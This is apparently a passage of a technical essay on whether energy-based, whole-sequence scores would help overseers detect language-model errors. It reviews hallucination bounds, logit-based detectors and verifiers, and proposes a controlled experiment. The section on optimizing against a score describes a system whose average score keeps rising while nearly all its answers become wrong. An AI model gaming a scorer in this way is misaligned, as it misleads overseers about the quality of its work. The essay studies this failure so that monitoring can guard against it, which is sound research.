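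The company presents this as a comparison between two ways of reasoning, but the systems also differed in training. Kona had learned Sudoku, while the language models had received no special training for it. According to the company, Kona learned the rules without seeing solved puzzles, and in a separate experiment it learned them from solutions with half of the entries hidden. The company also prevented the language models from running code, since they could have written a short program that solves any Sudoku by trial and error. That restriction is reasonable for a test of unaided reasoning, but someone who only needed a puzzle solved would have no reason to impose it.

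According to *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that has no energy and repeatedly refines its answer, solved 87.4 percent of Sudoku-Extreme. Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all older language models, solved none of it. The puzzles differ from those in Kona's contest, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. But the result shows that a model can gain a large lead over language models without an energy, by training on the puzzle and repeatedly revising the whole grid.

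Beyond this contest, Logical Intelligence claims in its posts that Kona can find the step that introduced a contradiction, but gives no measurements to support this. The posts also omit Kona's size and how it scores arguments in ordinary language. Aleph, a different system that coordinates Kona, language models and other tools, achieved the near-perfect result that the company reports on PutnamBench, a set of hard math problems with machine-checkable proofs. That result doesn't show how much Kona contributed.

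Sudoku also makes a whole-answer score unusually easy to learn, because a grid is correct exactly when no row, column or box repeats a digit. A few lines of code can check this without any learned energy, and can likewise check whether a travel plan stays within budget. But nobody has an exact rule for whether an essay's conclusion follows from its evidence, so a model has to learn that score from examples and can learn it wrongly.

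## Whether a whole-sequence score would help overseers

An overseer needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, but training on text produces a score that separates common texts from rare ones. Suppose that 60 of every 100 texts on the subject contain the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the other 40 contain a correct denial. A perfect model of these texts assigns the claim a probability of 0.6 and the denial 0.4. Their energies, the negative logarithms of these probabilities, are 0.51 and 0.92. Lower energy is better, so the false claim has the better score. Blondel and colleagues proved that the best local model and the best global model of the same texts assign the same probabilities, so normalizing over whole sequences doesn't help.

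Premise 5, the claim that a whole-sequence score would register errors, therefore holds only for improbable errors. Many errors are improbable. For example, few people who add 72 and 45 write 127. But the score can miss common mistakes and penalize a correct proof that takes an unfamiliar route.

### Errors in any model that fits its training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the errors a model writes to the errors its probabilities fail to detect. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a response as valid if its probability is above $1/n_{\text{wrong}}$, where $n_{\text{wrong}}$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong responses to any prompt. Half of the test cases are valid responses from the training distribution, and half are wrong responses picked uniformly at random. The chance that the model writes a wrong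 response then satisfies

$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classify}} - \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{classify}}$ is the share of test cases the classifier gets wrong, and $n_{\text{valid}}$ is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The term $\delta$ compares the total probability of all accepted responses under the model with their total probability in the training text. It is small after ordinary training, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

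The classifier can fail in two ways. It can accept wrong responses, but only those the model writes with a probability above $1/n_{\text{wrong}}$, so if it accepts many of them, the model writes wrong responses often. It can also reject valid responses that are common in the training text. The model must then give rejected responses the same total probability as the training text does, to within $\delta$. The valid responses among them can have a total probability of at most $n_{\text{valid}}/n_{\text{wrong}}$, because there are at most $n_{\text{valid}}$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/n_{\text{wrong}}$. The rest goes to wrong responses.

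For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half of the test cases wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which matches how often the model names a wrong date. For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. If that share is 20 percent, a model that fits the data will get at least about 20 percent of such facts wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Real data also contain misconceptions, which models copy.

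The bound holds for any model of the text distribution, including a globally normalized one, because the proof uses only the probabilities of complete responses. Kalai and colleagues state that the bound doesn't depend on next-word prediction. A model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it no longer fits the text, and $\delta$ is large.

Local and global models can still differ in how many errors they make. The bound on a model's error rate is lower when the model classifies better, and Lin and colleagues described texts that a compact energy-based model can check for validity but a compact next-token model can't rank reliably. But changing how a model is normalized can't supply a fact that is missing from the data, such as a person's birthday.

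### Detectors that use the logits

Some researchers try to get a better error signal from existing language models by using the logits before the softmax normalizes them. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among responses that Chakrabarti used. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable.

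Their method samples several responses and groups those with the same meaning. It treats the negative logit of each token as that token's energy. For a group $G$ among $n$ responses, where response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens with logits $q_{i,t}$, the energy is

$$U(G) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in G} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} q_{i,t}$$

A lower energy is meant to indicate a more reliable answer. Ma and colleagues tested this with two language models on factual questions in Chinese and on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions. The last column covers only the questions on which all responses agreed. Semantic entropy is always zero on those questions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

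| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy when all responses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When all responses agreed, the answer was still wrong on 14 to 44 percent of questions, depending on the model and the questions. Semantic energy detects some of these errors, though far from all. But the experiment's only baseline was semantic entropy, so it doesn't show that normalization hid the signal. The average log-probability of the same responses would also vary among questions where all responses agree, and might have detected the errors equally well.

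Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare two numbers from neighboring steps. In the notation used earlier, $q(s_t, y_t)$ is the logit of the token the model wrote, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the soft value of the prefix that this token creates, the logarithm of the next softmax's denominator. The spilled energy is

$$\Delta_t = q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

They interpret both terms as the negative energy of the same text, the prefix up to and including $y_t$. The logit gives this energy directly, and the soft value gives it by summing over everything that could come next. On this reading, the difference between the two should be zero, and a nonzero difference is a sign of error. Their method finds the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Rome" in a sentence about Italy's capital, and takes the lowest spilled energy among them.

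The evaluation covered nine benchmarks, including trivia, math and film reviews. The probes are classifiers trained on one benchmark and tested on all nine, with results averaged over the nine choices of training benchmark.

| Average AUROC | Llama 3 | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Logit of the answer | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
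| Probes | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Spilled energy | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Spilled energy needs no training, and on average it beat probes tested on tasks they hadn't been trained on. When the probes for Llama 3 Instruct were trained on the same benchmark they were tested on, their average AUROC rose to 0.86, and they beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks, by 17 to 48 points. Spilled energy's performance also varied widely by task. For the same model, its AUROC was 0.93 on one set of questions and 0.48 on film reviews.

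The method depends on first locating the answer tokens. Minut and colleagues report that using only these tokens improved the average AUROC by 24 percent. Without this step, the AUROC would be 0.49 if the 24 percent means percentage points and 0.59 if it means a relative gain. Punctuation and the first words of sentences often caused false alarms. In a separate test on sums of 13-digit numbers, spilled energy distinguished correct from incorrect results well, even when the incorrect result was off by at most 10. However, the researchers made these errors by adding random amounts to correct results, and a model may rate its own mistakes as more plausible.

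### A direct test of dropping the denominator

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* has the cleanest comparison between raw and normalized scores. For each of 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) gave a language model the background, the research question and one of 16 scientific hypotheses, only one of which was the paper's own. They scored each hypothesis by its average negative log-probability per token and by its average negative logit. The two scores differ only in that the first includes the softmax's denominator. The table gives the percentage of papers for which the correct hypothesis had the best score; guessing would give 6.25 percent.

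| Model | Normalized | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 41.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8 | 24.9 |
| Phi-4 | 32.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2 | 13.5 |
| All seven | 33.1 | 32.8 |

Dropping the denominator helped three models, hurt four and made almost no difference on average. Rajwal and colleagues caution that the 53.1 percent is the best of 14 results, picked afterward. They suggest that Gemma 2 did badly because its design limits the size of its final logits.

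The models also agreed much less on raw scores. All seven ranked the correct hypothesis first for 167 papers under the normalized score, but only 3 under the raw score. If their successes were independent, we would expect fewer than one such paper in either case. The normalized scores therefore depend heavily on something the models share, and much of what the raw scores add differs from model to model.

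GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, picked the correct hypothesis for only 16.6 percent of papers when the researchers asked it to rank all 16 hypotheses. They tried only one prompt, so this is weak evidence against asking models for their judgment. The models' shared preferences may also partly reflect style. Experts wrote the correct hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that these may read more fluently than the alternatives.

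Detectors that keep the denominator can also do fairly well. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average and the highest entropy of the next-token probabilities in a single response. Across 80 pairs of models and datasets, their detector did about as well as several methods that need many responses. Its AUROC for Llama 3 8B Instruct ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. They computed these figures on the same responses they used to calibrate the detector, which may inflate them slightly. Villani and colleagues also acknowledge that treating improbable responses as wrong misses some errors. When a model makes an error with high probability, the entropies look the same as for a correct response.

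### What next-token training leaves open

There is a more basic objection to reading energies from logits. As noted earlier, next-token training doesn't determine the logits' overall level, and this level can shift by a different amount after each prefix. Take any function $c(s)$ of the prefix and add it to all the logits after that prefix, so that $q'(s, j) = q(s, j) + c(s)$ for every candidate $j$. The new probabilities are

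$$\frac{e^{q(s, y) + c(s)}}{\sum_j e^{q(s, j) + c(s)}} = \frac{e^{c(s)}\, e^{q(s, y)}}{e^{c(s)} \sum_j e^{q(s, j)}} = \frac{e^{q(s, y)}}{\sum_j e^{q(s, j)}}$$

so every probability stays the same, and so does the training loss. But the choice of $c$ changes the energies. A token's raw energy falls by $c(s_t)$, and its spilled energy becomes

$$\Delta'_t = \Delta_t + c(s_t) - c(s_{t+1})$$

An engineer can add the same vector $v$ to the output weights of every token in a trained model. After a prefix with hidden state $h(s)$, this shifts every logit by $v \cdot h(s)$. The next-token probabilities stay the same, so the model generates text exactly as before, but a detector that uses the logits may give different warnings.

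Subtracting the same constant from every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but it can even reverse which answer semantic energy ranks as more reliable. Suppose that four of five responses give one answer, the fifth gives another, and the average logit is 20 in every response. The common answer has an energy of −16 and the rare one −4, so the common answer looks more reliable because its energy is lower. After subtracting 30 from every logit, the average is −10 and the energies are 8 and 2, so the rare answer looks more reliable.

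Spilled energy has one quantity that doesn't depend on this choice, apart from a constant. The log-probability of each token is $q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$. Nothing follows the end-of-sequence token, so its spilled energy is just its logit. Adding up the spilled energies of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)\big) + V(s_1) = \log p(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

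Moving each soft value one step over leaves only the one at the prompt, so shifting the logits changes the total by $c(x)$, which is the same for every response to that prompt. In the example below, models A and B have the same probabilities, but B's logits are all 4 lower at the second token and 2 higher at the end.

| Token | Log-probability in both models | Logit, A | Logit, B | Spilled energy, A | Spilled energy, B |
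|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| End | −0.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Total | −1.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The spilled energies of the first two tokens change sign, but their sum with the last token's spilled energy stays at 3.4. Even the sum of the raw logits differs between A and B. Training on text thus determines a whole-response energy only up to a constant for each prompt, and the part it determines is the ordinary log-probability.

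Spilled energy is the same quantity as the immediate score that Blondel and colleagues recover from a language model when they convert it into a global model. Their mapping gives no reason to expect this score to be zero. Choosing $c$ so that each soft value equals the log-probability of the response so far makes spilled energy zero at every token except the last, for right and wrong answers alike, without changing the model's predictions. Minut and colleagues explain in their conference slides that the two terms differ because training doesn't force them to be equal.

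### Why the detectors may still work

A function that the training loss does not determine can still be informative in a particular model. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies, but suggest that they behave like energies because of how training initializes and regularizes the network. (The loss does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. They describe it as unaffected by the scale of the logits, but doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87.) They think a network tends to produce larger logits for topics it has trained on extensively. If so, low logits may indicate that a question is unfamiliar, and models often get such questions wrong.

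The logit of a token is its log-probability plus the soft value of the prefix, so a detector that uses logits already includes the normalized signal. The soft value is a function of the hidden state, and probes have found information about errors in hidden states. The soft value is in effect a probe that nobody trained to detect errors. It may correlate with them, but there is no guarantee that the correlation is the same in every context.

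Results from Minut and colleagues fit this explanation. They also tested the negative soft value, which they call marginal energy, by itself. For Llama 3 Instruct, the lowest marginal energy among the answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.98 on one set of questions and 0.14 on film reviews. An AUROC of 0.14 means the detector usually ranks right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. The soft value was informative in both cases, but an overseer would have to know in advance whether a high or low value indicates an error.

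Researchers could test the explanation with little compute by adding random vectors to the output weights, as described above, and measuring how much a detector's accuracy changes. They could also train a model in a way that gives the level of the logits a meaning. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposed using the "extra degree of freedom" in a classifier's logits to represent how likely an input is, in addition to its label. In a language model, that level would still measure how common a text is, not whether it is true.

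### Scores that learn from right and wrong

Developers already have models that score complete responses. These include reward models, which learn from people's preferences, and verifiers, which learn from responses labeled right or wrong. A developer can use either with an ordinary language model. The small separate model that Manchingal and colleagues proposed is another of this kind.

For an overseer, the difference between preferences and labels matters more than the choice of normalization. A common way to train a reward model $R$ sets the probability that people prefer response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ at

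$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-))}}$$

Adding the same function of the prompt to both rewards doesn't change the training loss, so this training, like next-token training, does not determine a constant for each prompt. Suppose two answers to the hall problem score 2 and 1, and two answers to another question score 5 and 4. The overseer can tell which answer is better in each pair, but both answers to the other question could still be wrong despite their higher scores, so there is no firm basis for using a single alarm threshold for all questions.

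A verifier can instead output the probability $1/(1 + e^{-R(x, y)})$ that a response is right. Adding a constant to $R$ changes this probability and the training loss, so the labels determine the level of $R$. The labels also make the score a measure of correctness, at least on responses like those in training. If they mark the claim about the Great Wall as false, the verifier can learn to reject it no matter how often people repeat it.

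A verifier also has an easier task than the model that wrote the response. Kalai and colleagues point out that writing a valid response implicitly requires judging each candidate, while a verifier has to judge only one. Still, a verifier that can check 72 + 45 can't check a birthday it has never encountered unless it can look up the date.

### When the system optimizes the score

A score that works on ordinary responses may fail once a system uses it to choose what to write. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. If 80 percent of a model's solutions to a problem are right, about 99 percent of the accepted solutions will be right. On a problem so hard that only 1 percent are right, a system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts will end up with a wrong solution 84 percent of the time. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases,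 but on the hard problem the system submits many more wrong solutions, which gives the verifier more chances to accept one by mistake.

Training against the score can have a stronger effect. As explained earlier, the best possible result of reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Suppose that 80 percent of a model's responses are right and score 1, 19 percent are obviously wrong and score 0, and 1 percent are wrong but score 2 because the scorer mistakes them for excellent work.

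| Optimization | Right | Obviously wrong | Wrong with a top score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 89% | 8% | 3% | 0.95 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 89% | 3% | 8% | 1.05 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 35% | 0.1% | 65% | 1.65 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% | 2.00 |

Mild optimization improves the responses, but strong optimization makes nearly all of them wrong while the average score keeps rising. An overseer who watches only the score would think the responses were steadily improving. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

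Global normalization doesn't protect against this, since the distribution in the table is globally normalized. A system that revises each answer to lower its energy, as Logical Intelligence describes Kona, may be especially vulnerable. Its finished answers will tend to have low energy even when the energy function is wrong about them, because low energy is what the search looks for. An overseer would do better with a second score that the system doesn't use in training or search. That score should also be trained on different data, so that the two scores are less likely to share mistakes.

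Kalai and colleagues describe a milder example that affects current models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who optimize for such scores train models not to report doubt, which is one of the warnings an overseer wants.

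They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The average score from answering is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would score −1 on average by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

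### Where the error is, and why

Even an accurate score gives an overseer little to act on. If "23 guests" gets a bad score, the overseer doesn't know whether the model misread the question or made a mistake in the multiplication or addition. A bad score for a travel plan could mean that the plan exceeds the budget or that a museum is closed on the chosen day, which need different fixes.

Dividing the total among the tokens doesn't solve this. The sum of spilled energies shows that many different divisions are consistent with the same distribution over responses, so the share that falls on "127" may be unrelated to the mistake there. A more reliable method is to change one step, complete the solution again and compare the scores. If replacing 127 with 117 turns a bad score into a good one, the third step is probably wrong. But this requires a candidate correction, and a long proof has many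 steps to try.

A verifier that also scores unfinished solutions could show where the score drops. Its developers would need labels for individual steps and would have to decide whether a drop means that a step is false or that the model is unlikely to recover from it. A language model can name the step and the reason in a written explanation, although the explanation may be wrong. If a system reasons in latent space, using vectors instead of words, overseers have no text to search for the error.

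### An experiment that would test premise 5

None of these studies compares a globally normalized model with a locally normalized one as a detector of errors while keeping everything else equal. Such an experiment could start from one pretrained language model, which writes all the solutions. Researchers would then train several scorers with the same number of parameters, the same texts and the same amount of computation:

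| Scorer | Reads the text | Normalization | Uses labels of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | left to right | at each token | no |
| Fill-in-the-blank model | in both directions | at each token | no |
| Energy model | left to right | whole sequence | no |
| Energy model | in both directions | whole sequence | no |
| Verifier | in both directions | none | yes |

The fill-in-the-blank model, which predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides, is included because the energy models of Yuntian Deng and colleagues gained much of their advantage from reading in both directions. Comparing this model with the bidirectional energy model would help separate that advantage from the effect of global normalization, although the two still differ in their training objectives. The researchers would also train a probe on the writer's hidden states with the verifier's labels.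 The probe is far smaller than the other scorers, so they should report its compute use separately. They should also fine-tune a copy of each energy model on the same labels, since otherwise the verifier and the probe would have information that the energy models lack.

The test should use errors that the writer made without prompting, because planted errors can be easier to detect. The problems should include long calculations, questions about common misconceptions, and plans that satisfy every local requirement but exceed the total budget. For each problem, the test should include a right and a wrong solution from the same writer, so that a scorer can't succeed by recognizing hard problems. If a scorer ranks 80 percent of 2,000 such pairs correctly, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, small enough to detect a difference of 5 points between two scorers.

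Ranking pairs correctly isn't enough for a scorer to work as an alarm, so the researchers should also set one threshold for all problems and measure how many errors each scorer catches when it flags 1 percent of correct solutions. They could also check whether each scorer helps locate the first false step in the solutions it flags. They should then train the model that writes the solutions against each score and repeat the test on new solutions, with people or exact rules judging which are correct.

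Premise 5 would gain support if the energy models trained without labels detected more errors than the locally normalized scorers that read in the same direction, especially in the over-budget plans. If the fill-in-the-blank model did equally well, the benefit would come from reading the finished text in both directions. If only the scorers trained with labels did well, collecting labeled errors would help overseers more than changing how language models normalize their probabilities.
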